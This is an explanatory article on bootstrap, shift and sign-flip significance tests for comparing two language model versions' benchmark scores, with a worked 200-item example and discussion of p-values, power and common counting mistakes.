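# Bootstrap tests for comparing model evaluation scores: resampling under the null hypothesis or under the observed difference

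## What a test of two evaluation scores has to establish

A bootstrap test for comparing evaluation scores is a way to judge whether chance could explain the gap between two models' scores on the same test items. It is usually needed after an update, when a new version of a language model has a higher or lower average score on a benchmark than the old one and someone has to decide whether the model changed or the items happened to favour one version. The items may be maths problems or prompts that probe for unsafe behaviour; *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to shifts in how a model tends to behave. The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), simulates chance variation by drawing many artificial test sets from the real one and recomputing the gap on each. Analysts differ on how to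 turn those recomputed gaps into a p-value. Some leave the observed gap in the data they resample, while others remove it first so that the artificial test sets are drawn as if the two versions were equally good.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The omission matters even on large benchmarks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) tested every pair of nine models using their published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Three is an upper bound, because only the overall accuracies were public and a test that matched scores question by question would have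 been better able to detect small differences.

### Chance, and the population behind the items

Scores vary by chance for two reasons, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of items. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both would give the same answers every time. On another hundred questions of the same kind, either model's total would vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is little evidence that B is better. Prediction noise arises because language models normally sample their output at random, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. When each model answers each item once, the spread of scores across items reflects both kinds of noise combined. An analyst can separate the two by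 running each model several times on the same items.

Talking about "another hundred questions" assumes that there is a population to draw them from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. It treats the items as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen super-population of questions, and the quantity of interest is the average score over that population. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) points out that without this assumption, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and "no hypothesis test is ..."

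That is right when answers are deterministic but slightly too strong otherwise, since a rerun with freshly sampled answers would give a different gap on the same items. Wang recommends measuring prediction noise alone when only a specific set of questions matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of a February 2026 publication from the US standards agency, names the two targets benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also carry uncertainty about which items ended up in the benchmark.

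A bootstrap over items addresses generalized accuracy, so its conclusion applies only to the population the items represent. For most benchmarks that population is partly hypothetical, because the people who built them wrote or collected the items rather than drawing them at random from a complete list. A significant result supports a claim about further items produced in the same way. The test also assumes that the items are independent draws, which is false when, for example, several questions concern one passage.

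### A running example

Suppose we run both versions on all 200 items of an evaluation and score each result 1 for success or 0 for failure.

| | Old version succeeds | Old version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New version succeeds** | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| **New version fails** | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| **Total** | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The new version scores 150/200, or 75%, and the old one 138/200, or 69%. The item difference D_i is the new version's score on item i minus the old version's. It equals +1 on 24 items, −1 on 12 and 0 on the remaining 164. The observed difference d is the average of the item differences, (24 − 12)/200 = 0.06. Only the 36 discordant items, those on which exactly one version succeeds, provide evidence of a change in either direction.

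How far might d lie from the true difference, the one over the whole population of items? The standard error gives the typical distance. It is the standard deviation that d would show across many fresh draws of 200 items, and an analyst can estimate it from the variance of the item differences:

SE(d) = √(Var(D) / n)

For yes/no scores, Wang's formula for that variance adds the share of items that only the new version solves to the share that only the old version solves, then subtracts the square of the difference between the two shares. Here Var(D) = 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.1764, so SE(d) = √(0.1764/200) ≈ 0.030. The observed difference of 0.06 is almost exactly two standard errors from zero, so the case is borderline.

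### What pairing buys

The calculation above depends on both versions having been tested on the same items. An analyst who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate samples and add their variances. Wang compares this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. A difference in difficulty can't explain the gap if both students took the same exam.

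The gain shows up in the variance of a difference:

Var(D) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two versions tend to succeed on the same items. For yes/no scores, it equals the share of items that both solve minus the product of the two success rates: 126/200 − 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.1125. The separate variances are 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Subtracting twice the covariance from their sum, 0.4014, gives 0.1764, the same figure as before.

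Without pairing, the standard error would be √(0.4014/200) ≈ 0.045, and the difference of 0.06 would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Matching the paired precision with separate samples would take about 455 items per version instead of 200, or 2.3 times as many. Kotawala found a similar ratio in 40 comparisons among open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

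Miller describes the reduction in standard error from pairing as free, because the same questions are usually hard for different models to some extent. This overlap should be greater than usual for two versions of one model. Pairing would not reduce the standard error if the covariance were zero, and would increase it if the covariance were negative, though a negative covariance would be an odd result for an update.

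### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement being tested. Here, the null hypothesis is that the true difference over the population of items is zero. (Tests for regressions sometimes use another value, such as a tolerable loss of two points.) The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or that the old version is better. Both misreadings are easy to make, and the second comes up again with one form of the bootstrap test.

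A one-sided test counts only differences that are at least as large as the observed one and favour the version that came out ahead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) sets out this form, with the null hypothesis that the difference is zero or less. A two-sided test counts differences at least that large in either direction, and when the distribution is symmetric its p-value is twice the one-sided value. A developer who would act on a drop as readily as on a gain needs the two-sided test, and should choose it before seeing which version scored higher.

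Under the normal curve, as a first approximation, the running example's difference of 2.02 standard errors has a one-sided p-value of about 0.022 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.043. The unpaired calculation would have given a two-sided p-value of about 0.18.

The analyst also fixes a significance level in advance, conventionally 5%, and declares a difference when the p-value falls below it. Declaring a difference when the null hypothesis is true is a Type I error, and a sound test at the 5% level produces one in 5% of such cases. An analyst can check for this error by testing a model against itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind on two samples from the same model, where any declared difference is a false alarm. Missing a real difference is a Type II error, and power is the probability of detecting a true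 difference of a given size.

Power depends heavily on the number of items. Miller derives a sample-size formula which, with one answer per item, reduces to

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × Var(D) / δ²

where δ is the true difference to detect, and the two z values come from the normal curve: 1.96 for a two-sided 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. With the variance of the running example and δ = 0.06, the answer is about 385 items. An evaluation of 200 items would catch a true difference of that size only about half the time. In Miller's own worked case, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items. These are planning figures. Kotawala warns against computing power from the observed difference and then using it to argue that a particular ranking is true or false.

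When a p-value is near the significance threshold, the choice of test can determine whether a difference counts as significant. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. On the same data, one standard test for paired yes/no scores gives p = 0.049 and a closely related test gives p = 0.054. With p-values this close to 5%, small differences in how a bootstrap test works also matter.

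### The bootstrap, and where its distribution sits

The standard error formula covers simple averages. Many evaluations use other metrics, such as F1, which combines two kinds of error rate over a whole test set and has no equally simple formula. The bootstrap works for these as well. Since nobody can draw fresh items from the unseen population, the analyst lets the test set stand in for it:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each drawn item brings both versions' scores with it, which preserves the pairing.
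2. Compute the difference on this resample and call it d*.
3. Repeat, often 10,000 times, and look at the distribution of the d* values.

One resample of the running example might contain 27 items that only the new version solved and 10 that only the old one solved, giving d* = 0.085. The next might contain 19 and 15, giving d* = 0.02. Boos (2003), in *Introduction to the Bootstrap World*, attributes the bootstrap's popularity to this idea of a parallel world in which the analyst knows everything and can obtain any quantity by simulation. The parallel world matches the real one only if the test set resembles the population, so Dror and colleagues consider the bootstrap less effective on small test sets.

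Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, which is correct for the standard error. In the running example, the standard deviation of the d* values settles at 0.030, the same figure the formula gave. The simple case is still useful because the simulation can be checked against the formula.

A p-value is defined on the assumption that the true difference is zero, so calculating it requires differences that centre on zero. The test set has a difference of 0.06, so the differences in resamples from it centre on 0.06 instead. The share of d* values at least as large as d would therefore be about one half for almost any data set, however strong the evidence. Boos's rule is that resampling must take place under an appropriate null hypothesis to get a p-value, but not to get standard errors or confidence intervals.

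Researchers have responded in two ways. One is to leave the observed difference in and calculate the share of resamples in which the version that originally scored higher scores lower or ties. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a study of software that identifies which expressions in a Bengali text refer to the same thing, uses a two-sided version of this method. It resamples the score differences on 71 test documents and doubles the share of resamples whose mean difference has the opposite sign to the observed one. The other response is to impose the null hypothesis before counting. The software library that Chandrahas describes can do this either by shifting the item differences so that they average zero and then resampling them, or by randomly flipping the sign of each item difference, which is equivalent to swapping the two versions' scores on that item.

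The null hypothesis fixes only the centre of the distribution. The spread and shape have to be estimated from the only data available, which show a difference of 0.06.

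## Resampling with the observed difference left in

An ordinary bootstrap centres the d* values on the observed difference, d. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, stresses that drawing more resamples does not move that centre closer to the population value. The resamples are useful for estimating error. Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, describe the central idea as using the distribution of d* − d, which a computer can generate, in place of the unobservable distribution of d minus the true difference.

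With a standard error of 0.030, the running example's d probably lies within about 0.06 of the true difference. Fresh test sets would give differences scattered around the true difference, but every resampled difference d* also includes the error in d. Efron and colleagues show that this roughly doubles the variance, so d* typically lies about 0.042 from the true difference, compared with 0.030 for d.

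An analyst can get a meaningless number near one half, a usable p-value or an estimate of power from the same 10,000 values of d*, depending on which values they count.

### Counting resamples at or above the observed difference

An analyst who forgets that a p-value assumes the null hypothesis will count the resamples with d* at or above d. In the running example, their share is about 0.53. It is close to one half because the d* values are centred on d, and slightly above one half because about 7% of resamples land on exactly d = 0.06.

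The strength of the evidence hardly affects this share. It would be 0.53 whether the two versions had split the 36 discordant items evenly or the new version had won all 36.

An extreme case comes from a question on a mailing list for the statistical software R, which Snow (2020) answered in *Bootstrap P-Value*. The questioner had simulated two groups with means of 10.5 and 1.5. The 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 8.91 to 9.06, far from zero, yet the calculated "p-value" was 0.48.

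So the mistake hides real differences. A developer who used this count to check whether an update had made a model less safe would find no drop significant, however large.

Hall and Wilson wrote *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing* (1991) partly in response to an influential medical statistics paper that had made this mistake. Their first guideline is to resample the distance between the new estimate and the original estimate, θ* − θ̂, rather than the distance to the null value, θ* − θ₀. For a comparison of two versions, that means using d* − d rather than d* − 0.

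Their example uses 20 temperature readings with a mean of 454.6°C and a standard error of 4.034. The null hypothesis is a true mean of 440, so the observed gap is 14.6, or 3.6 standard errors. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a critical value, the size of gap that only 5% of the resampled gaps exceed. With 499 resamples, Hall and Wilson found:

| Resampled quantity | 5% critical value | Observed gap | Result |
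|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the resampled mean from 440 (uncentred) | 21.0 | 14.6 | No rejection |
| Distance of the resampled mean from 454.6 (centred) | 7.4 | 14.6 | Rejection |

The test fails because the uncentred critical value is the observed gap plus about 1.6 standard errors. A larger observed gap increases the resampled gaps by the same amount, and the critical value rises with them, so the observed gap still falls below it. Hall and Wilson suggest trying a null value of 0°C. The gap would then be 454.6 and the critical value about 461, so the test would accept the hypothesis that the readings came from a population with a mean of zero.

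A test's power should rise towards 100% as the true value moves away from the null hypothesis. It does with the centred distances, but Hall and Wilson note that with the uncentred distances it falls to at most the significance level. For an average whose resampled distribution is symmetric, the uncentred test can never reject the null hypothesis, because about half of the resampled distances are always larger than the observed one.

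The medical paper compared two models of deaths from coronary heart disease among smokers and non-smokers. The models' goodness-of-fit statistics differed by 9.68, and the resampled differences also averaged close to 9.68, so the comparison had almost no power. When Hall and Wilson simulated data from each fitted model separately, they obtained significance levels of 0.005 for one model and 0.15 for the other, so the data did provide evidence against one of them.

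Snow's advice on the mailing list is to subtract the null value, rather than the observed difference, from the resampled differences. This is compatible with the guideline, though it looks like the opposite, because the right value to subtract depends on what the result is compared with. An analyst may compare d* with zero, or compare d* − d with d, which is the shift test, but comparing d* with d is a mistake.

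### The below-zero count

Comparing d* with zero gives a method that Koehn (2004) proposed in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*. Koehn needed a test for BLEU, a score for how far a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the usual standard error formula does not apply. The method, called paired bootstrap resampling, works as follows:

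1. Translate one test set with both systems.
2. Draw sentences from it with replacement to make a virtual test set of the same size, keeping both systems' translations of each sentence.
3. Compute both BLEU scores on the virtual test set and note which system scored higher.
4. Repeat this, say 1,000 times. If one system wins at least 95% of the time, conclude that it is better.

The rule is equivalent to requiring that the apparent winner lose or tie in no more than 5% of resamples. This share, the below-zero count, is about 2.6% in the running example, where the old version wins in 1.7% of resamples and ties in another 0.9%.

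Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, write out Koehn's method as an algorithm that counts only outright losses and leaves out ties, which would give 0.017 here. Doubling for a two-sided test gives 0.051 with ties and 0.034 without, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only if ties are left out. Including ties is safer and fits the definition of a p-value, which covers differences "at least as large" as the one observed.

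Koehn tested the method on a corpus of 30,000 sentences available in 11 European languages. The competing systems were copies of one translation program, each trained to translate a different language into English. Koehn split the corpus into 100 test sets of 300 sentences, drawing each set from across the corpus because neighbouring sentences tend to be similarly hard. He treated the score on all 30,000 sentences as the true score.

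By that standard, the Spanish system was 2.0 BLEU points better than the Danish one. The method correctly identified the Spanish system as better on 65 of the 100 test sets and was inconclusive on the rest. With test sets of 600 sentences, the share of correct conclusions rose to 96%. For Portuguese against Danish, where the true gap was only 0.5 points, the method gave 12 correct conclusions and one wrong one on test sets of 300 sentences.

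The significance level limits the Type I error rate. It doesn't control the share of declared differences that are wrong, which also depends on power and on how many of the comparisons involve a real difference. Koehn's remark that one conclusion in 20 is expected to be wrong at the 95% level therefore doesn't hold in general. All nine pairs of systems in Koehn's study differed, by between 0.5 and 5.1 points, so the experiment provides good evidence about power but little about Type I error.

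The rule can declare either system the winner. If two systems were equally good, each would win 95% of the resamples on about 5% of test sets, so the rule would declare a winner about 10% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level has to double the count of resampled differences below zero, or equivalently require one system to win 97.5% of the resamples.

Many papers reach the same result through a confidence interval. The 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the d* values. It excludes zero when fewer than 2.5% of the resamples fall at zero or on the losing side, so this check amounts to a two-sided below-zero count at the 5% level. In the running example, the interval runs from 0 to 0.12. It just touches zero, which agrees with the doubled count of 0.051, just above the 5% level.

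Kotawala defines the paired bootstrap test in this form and recommends it for graded scores. In simulations with paired yes/no scores, the test's Type I error rate stayed within 0.9 percentage points of the intended 5%, about as close as the standard tests came. Those simulations used test sets of 500 items, so they are not evidence about much smaller ones.

The equivalence fails if the interval is two-sided and the count is one-sided. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) calls a difference significant when the 95% interval excludes zero, but reports one-sided p-values. *Compared to What?* (2026) also reports a two-sided interval and a one-sided count, but states that the count decides significance. A count of 0.026, as in the running example, would be significant under the second paper's rule but not the first's.

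### Why the count can serve as a p-value

Graham and colleagues observe that Koehn's method "makes no attempt to simulate the null hypothesis distribution," but in their comparisons it gave nearly the same results as tests that do. The results are similar because of how the count uses the distribution of errors.

The p-value for the running example is the probability of an error of +0.06 or more when the true difference is zero. The values of d* − d across resamples estimate the distribution of errors. A resample with d* at or below zero has d* − d of −0.06 or less, so the fraction of such resamples estimates the probability of an error of −0.06 or less. If the error distribution is symmetric about zero, the two probabilities are equal.

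The second condition, besides symmetry, is that the errors would have the same spread and shape around a true difference of zero as around one of 0.06. Dalgaard (2009), in *p-values from bootstrap*, calls this approximate translation invariance and warns that it may not hold well enough in small samples. The resamples can't confirm it because they show the distribution for only one value of the true difference. Dalgaard adds that bootstrap confidence intervals depend on the same assumption, so replacing the p-value with an interval does not avoid it.

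Efron and colleagues illustrate both the agreement and its limits with a method that biologists use to judge a branch of an evolutionary tree. The method takes the share of resampled trees containing the branch as the confidence in it. This share corresponds to one minus the share of resampled differences below zero. In a simplified version, the data are a point on a plane, and the null hypothesis holds on the far side of a boundary 1.5 standard deviations away. Resampling around the observed point puts 93.3% of the resampled points on the same side of the boundary as that point. A conventional test resamples around the nearest point on the boundary and also gives a confidence level of 93.3%, so the p-value is 0.067 with both methods.

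That result holds only when the boundary of the null region is straight. When Efron and colleagues replaced the straight boundary with a circle around the null region, the share rose to 94.9% while the conventional level fell to 91.4%. The apparent p-value was therefore 0.051, when the conventional one was 0.086. On real malaria data, resampling gave 96.5% confidence in one branch of the tree, and a corrected calculation gave 94.2%.

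For the difference between two averages, the boundary between "new version better" and "old version better" is straight. For a metric such as F1, which combines several counts non-linearly, the boundary is curved. The below-zero count may then be somewhat too small or too large, by an amount that depends on the metric and the number of items. The malaria example suggests that this error could change a verdict near the 5% line but would not overturn a clear one.

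The count is also easy to misread as the probability that the old version is really at least as good. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), for example, calls the share of resamples that one model wins the "empirical probability" that that model outperformed the other. The phrase accurately describes the resamples, but a reader could easily take it as a statement about the models.

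Efron and colleagues show that this reading requires a flat prior, meaning that the analyst considered every possible true difference equally plausible before seeing any data. A flat prior is hard to defend for a model update, since small changes are more common than large ones. Suppose instead that updates of this kind typically move the score by about three points in either direction, so that the prior is a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. The probability that the new version is better is then about 92%, compared with 97% from the resamples.

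The share of wins also depends on what is resampled. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled whole tasks to see how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks. One model came first in 52% of resamples and another in 42%. Leaving out a single task changed the figures to 27% and 67%.

### Power at the observed difference

An analyst can also run a significance test on every resample. For the running example, this means dividing each d* by the standard error from the same resample and checking whether the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The share of resamples where it is estimates how often the test would detect a difference if the true difference were 0.06. *Bootstrap hypothesis testing for some common statistical problems* (2007) notes that a power calculation needs resamples drawn under a specific alternative, and here the observed difference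 left in the data is that alternative.

The estimated power in the running example is about 52%, in line with the sample-size formula. This is not a p-value, so being close to 50% does not mean that the evidence for a change is no better than chance. The share of resamples at or above d also estimates power, but for a test whose critical value equals the observed difference, and that power is always about one half.

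Power calculated in this way is known as observed power. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that it adds nothing to the interpretation of a result, because the p-value already determines it. For a one-sided test based on the normal curve,

observed power = 1 − Φ(z_α − z_p)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z_α is the critical value (1.645 at the 5% level) and z_p is the observed difference in standard errors. The formula contains nothing else from the data. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, 0.01 to about 75% and 0.20 to about 21%.

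Hoenig and Heisey point out that, of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the smaller p-value and so provides stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if observed power was high and the test still found nothing, there is probably no effect.

Replication Index, a blog on statistical power, finds this objection to observed power unconvincing, since many statistical quantities are transformations of one another. A transformation can make a result easier to understand. An observed power of 52% shows more clearly than a p-value of 0.043 that a repeat of the evaluation might well fail to reach significance. But Hoenig and Heisey's point is that observed power adds no evidence beyond the p-value.

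Observed power is also a poor estimate of actual power. In the running example, the percentile interval for the true difference runs from 0 to 0.12. The power of the test on 200 items would be 5% if the true difference were 0 and about 98% if it were 0.12, so an observed power of 52% is compatible with almost any actual power. Koehn's 65% is much more informative because it came from 100 separate test sets.

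Resampling with the difference left in is still useful for planning an evaluation if the analyst treats the difference as an assumption. Kotawala took three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6.3 to 10.1 points and used a formula to calculate how many items a test would need for 80% power at those gaps. He then drew 1,000 resamples of that size for each pair and ran McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no scores, on each. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 79.6% to 82.7% of the resamples. Because the formula and the resamples used the same observed gaps, the close match shows that the formula works on real scores, but not that the models truly differ by those amounts.

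## Resampling with the null hypothesis imposed

Removing the observed difference from the data requires assumptions about what the scores would look like if the two versions were equally good, which aren't needed when the difference is left in. Even with a true difference of zero, the item differences could be widely or narrowly spread, symmetric or lopsided, and the versions could make the same mistakes or different ones. Each construction below makes different assumptions about these details, so each tests a slightly different null hypothesis.

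### Shifting the differences

The shift test keeps the shape of the observed item differences and moves them all by the same amount so that they average zero:

1. Subtract d from every item difference D_i.
2. Draw n of the shifted differences with replacement and take their average.
3. Repeat, say 10,000 times. The one-sided p-value is the share of these averages at or above d.

In the running example, the 24 differences of +1 become 0.94, the 12 differences of −1 become −1.06, and the 164 zeros become −0.06. No pair of yes/no scores could produce these values, but that does not matter here because the test uses only their average.

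An analyst can also resample the original data and subtract d from each d* at the end. For averages this is the same calculation. If a resample contains items i₁, …, iₙ, the average of their shifted differences is

(1/n) Σ (D_iⱼ − d) = (1/n) Σ D_iⱼ − d = d* − d

The test counts resamples with d* − d ≥ d. Adding d to both sides gives

d* ≥ 2d

In *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) count the resamples whose difference exceeds 2d, where d is the observed difference. They use 2d because the resamples are centred on d rather than zero, so a chance gain of size d takes them to 2d.

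In the running example, d* is at or above 0.12 in about 2.7% of resamples, so the one-sided p-value is 0.027. A two-sided test also counts the resamples where d* is at or below −0.12, which brings the p-value to 0.053.

The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* gives an example with ten documents. Classifier A labels seven correctly and classifier B five, so d = 0.2. The chapter shows two resamples, with differences of 0 and −0.1, neither of which reaches the threshold of 2d = 0.4. The share of all possible resamples that reach it is 0.27, which is very weak evidence that A is better.

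The chapter's formula counts resamples at exactly 2d, but its description of the algorithm leaves them out. Reading notes on the rule from ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, leave them out too. Excluding them would lower the running example's one-sided p-value from 0.027 to about 0.018. They belong in the count for the same reason that ties belong in the below-zero count.

Of the constructions for paired scores, the shift test has the least demanding null hypothesis, which requires only that the true average difference is zero. The test takes the spread and skewness from the data. The tradeoff is that its p-value is only approximate. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) simulated evaluations of search engines on 25 to 100 topics and found that the shift test's p-values tended to be too small unless the sample was large.

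### Swapping the two versions' scores

The sign-flip test doesn't draw items at all. Every item stays in the data exactly once, and chance decides only which version gets which score:

1. For each item, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two versions' scores, which reverses the sign of D_i. On tails, leave them alone.
2. Compute the average difference over all items.
3. Repeat, and count the share of averages at or above d.

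Every pattern of swaps has an opposite pattern that gives the same difference with its sign reversed, so the distribution is symmetric about zero even if the observed item differences are lopsided.

Swapping changes nothing on the 164 items where both versions scored the same, so the test reduces to 36 coin tosses, one for each item where they differed. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least 24 heads, which is 0.033. The two-sided p-value is 0.065. Both are higher than the shift test's p-values, mainly because each flip changes the net number of wins by two, which leaves fewer possible totals and makes a tie with the observed result more likely.

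With N items there are 2^N patterns of swaps, so analysts usually sample some at random. They should count the real data as one more pattern, which adds one to both the number of extreme results and the number of patterns. The Type I guarantee then holds for any fixed number of sampled patterns, as *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) notes in applying the test to training data. But sampling is often unnecessary. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) computes the exact distribution by adding the items one at a time, each with its two possible contributions. For the accuracy of two systems on 10,000 sentences, this took about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than sampling 20,000 patterns.

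Swapping makes sense only if the two versions are exchangeable, meaning that the pair of scores on an item would be just as likely with the version labels reversed. Zmigrod and colleagues express the null hypothesis as independence between labels and scores, so that knowing which version produced a score gives no information about the score. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) states it as the hypothesis that the two systems are identical. For a plain average, it is enough that the item differences are symmetric about zero, which is a slightly weaker condition.

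Both conditions are stronger than equal means. Suppose an update lowers a graded score by 0.1 on 90% of items and raises it by 0.9 on the other 10%. The true average difference is zero, but the versions are not exchangeable, because a gap of 0.9 always favors the updated version. A test set of ten items has a 35% chance of including none of the large gains. All ten differences are then −0.1, and only 2 of the 1,024 sign patterns are as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 0.002. The test would therefore indicate a decline at least 35% of the time when the average had not changed.

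The shift test would also fail on those ten items. Subtracting the average would leave ten zeros, so the test's p-value would be 0. The test uses the right null hypothesis, but the sample contains none of the rare gains that would make that hypothesis true.

Dutz and Zhang (2025), in *Limitations of Randomization Tests in Finite Samples*, prove that no set of swaps gives an exact test of equal means when the item differences can take more than four values. Such a test needs two data sets that aren't just reorderings of each other and are equally likely under every population the null hypothesis allows. These exist if the null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, because a difference of +0.2 is then as likely as one of −0.2. They don't exist if the null hypothesis is only that the mean is zero, because for any two data sets that aren't reorderings of each other, some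 population with mean zero makes one more likely than the other. The most important exception for model evaluations is yes/no scores, where the differences can only be −1, 0 or +1 and a mean of zero implies symmetry.

*Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) shows that when the means are equal, the Type I error rate of a random sign-flip test approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, even without symmetry, provided extreme values are not too common. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves a similar result for independent groups of observations.

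The approximation can work in small samples too. Konietschke and Pauly (2013), in *Bootstrapping and permuting paired t-test type statistics*, simulated pairs whose two members had equal means but distributions of different shapes. With only seven pairs, swapping within pairs kept the Type I error rate close to 5%. The rate was slightly too high when one member was normally distributed, the other was strongly skewed, and the two were negatively correlated. Scores from two versions of one model should rarely be negatively correlated, so sign flips are a reasonable test of equal means unless a few large differences in one direction dominate the average.

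### Versions tested on different items

Sometimes the versions have no items in common, perhaps because the developer replaced a leaked test set between releases. An analyst then has no item differences to shift or flip, and can impose the null hypothesis in one of two ways.

One way to impose the null hypothesis is to pool the scores from both versions, draw a new sample for each version from the pool with replacement, and take the difference between the averages. Boos points out that this imposes equal distributions, not just equal means, because both samples come from the same pool. A permutation test has the same null hypothesis but divides the pool between the versions without replacement.

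The other way is to centre each sample separately. The analyst subtracts each version's average from its scores, then resamples each version from its own centred scores. The two averages are now equal, but each version's scores keep their own spread and shape.

The choice hardly matters for yes/no scores, because two versions with the same success rate have the same score distribution. If the running example's scores had come from separate sets of items, the pooled success rate would be 288/400, or 72%. Either method would then give a two-sided p-value of about 0.20, compared with 0.053 for the paired shift test.

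With graded scores, the choice can matter a great deal. If the new version has m items and the old one n, the true variance of the difference between the averages is

σ²_new / m + σ²_old / n

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, derive the variance that reshuffling a pooled sample produces. When the means are equal, their formula for large samples reduces to

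σ²_new / n + σ²_old / m

Pooling therefore divides each version's variance by the other version's sample size. The two expressions agree when the sample sizes or the variances are equal.

Suppose the new version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on 100 items, and the old version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on 400 items. The true standard error of the difference in means is 0.030, but the pooled estimate is 0.018. If the means were equal, a two-sided test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 25% of the time. With the sample sizes reversed, the false positive rate would be about 0.1%, and the test would miss many real differences.

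Chung and Romano warn that such a test can also get the direction wrong. If it gives too many significant results when the means are equal, it will give nearly as many when the new version is slightly worse, and some of those results will show the new version ahead.

Boos concluded that the permutation method cannot handle a null hypothesis that specifies only equal means. That is true of exact tests, but Chung and Romano later showed that dividing the difference by its standard error in every reshuffle gives the right error rate in large samples. In simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the undivided difference produced too many rejections, and dividing it made the rejection rate approximately correct.

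### Simulating from a model fitted under the null

An analyst can also write down a model of the scores, fit it with the null hypothesis as a constraint and generate artificial data from the result. In the running example, a simple model has three outcomes for each item: only the new version succeeds, only the old one succeeds, or they score the same. The null hypothesis says that the first two are equally likely. The best fit under that constraint splits the 36 discordant items evenly, which gives probabilities of 9%, 9% and 82%. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

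1. Generate 200 items from these probabilities.
2. Compute the difference between the versions.
3. Repeat, and count the share of differences at or above 0.06.

The one-sided p-value is 0.028 and the two-sided p-value is 0.056. The simulated differences are all possible values, unlike the shifted differences. The number of discordant items also varies between data sets, which it doesn't in the sign-flip test. The two-sided p-values from the shift test, the sign-flip test and the fitted model are all above 0.05, while the normal curve gave 0.043.

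A model can also include features such as item difficulty while constraining the version to have no effect. MacKinnon (2007), in *Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, strongly recommends generating data that satisfy the null hypothesis where possible. A constrained model has fewer quantities to estimate, so the estimates are usually more precise, which helps keep the Type I error rate near its intended level.

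The drawback is that every other assumption in the model becomes part of the null hypothesis. MacKinnon describes simulation-based tests for unequal variances that assume a particular distribution of errors. If that assumption is wrong, some of these tests reject the null hypothesis far too often or far too rarely, and a larger sample does not correct this.

The shift and sign-flip tests are also simulations from a constrained model, though a very simple one. Suppose each item difference equals a constant plus an error. The null hypothesis sets the constant to zero, so the fitted errors are the item differences themselves. Centring these errors and resampling them gives the shift test. Multiplying each one by +1 or −1 at random gives the sign-flip test, which econometricians call a form of the "wild bootstrap". According to simulations that MacKinnon cites, random signs usually work better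 than other multipliers when the errors are roughly symmetric. If the errors are strongly skewed, unequal multipliers that preserve some of the skewness may be better.

When it isn't possible to generate data that satisfy the null hypothesis, MacKinnon advises centring the resampled statistic on the estimate from the real data, as the shift test does. This is also Hall and Wilson's first guideline.

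### Metrics that are not averages

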